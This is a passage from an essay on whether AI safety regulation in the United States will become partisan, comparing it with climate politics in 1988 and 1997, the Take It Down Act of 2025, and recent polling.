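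It is already late to keep AI a low-profile issue. In April, Sun (2026) wrote in *AI populism's warning shots* that AI was growing in importance to American voters faster than any other issue. In August, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* said the level of attention to AI felt very different from six months earlier. Trump's "hoax" post and the midterm campaign followed. Congress might still quietly pass technical measures, such as testing standards, inside a larger bill, but it would be much harder to hide a power to halt a company's most valuable product.

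### Does every prominent issue become partisan?

Some forum writers think campaigners have little control over whether an issue becomes partisan. One expects AI safety to be partisan by 2028 whatever campaigners do, because a two-party system divides voters along party lines on every issue they notice. Public opinion in the autumn of 1997 supports this view, since strong partisans moved apart on global warming within months of it filling the news.

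The 1980s suggest that public attention alone does not make an issue partisan. The environment became much more prominent over that decade, yet the gap between the parties on environmental spending closed. In the summer of 1988 the greenhouse effect was on television, and both presidential candidates promised to act. Voters heard a great deal about the subject in both 1988 and 1997, but by 1997 the parties' leaders were telling them opposite things.

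Congress has also passed a prominent law on AI with almost no opposition. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Melania Trump campaigned for it, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it. No leader of either party had a reason to defend such images, and the law put very little burden on AI developers. A limit on frontier models would burden them far more, so the law's passage is weak evidence that both parties would accept one.

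A reply to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* suggests that AI may divide nationalists from internationalists rather than left from right. The writer points out that Reform UK's potential voters split almost evenly over climate action, even though the party is on the right. In the United States, though, the two divisions may largely overlap, since most Democrats in the Fox News poll in May wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI and most Republicans did not.
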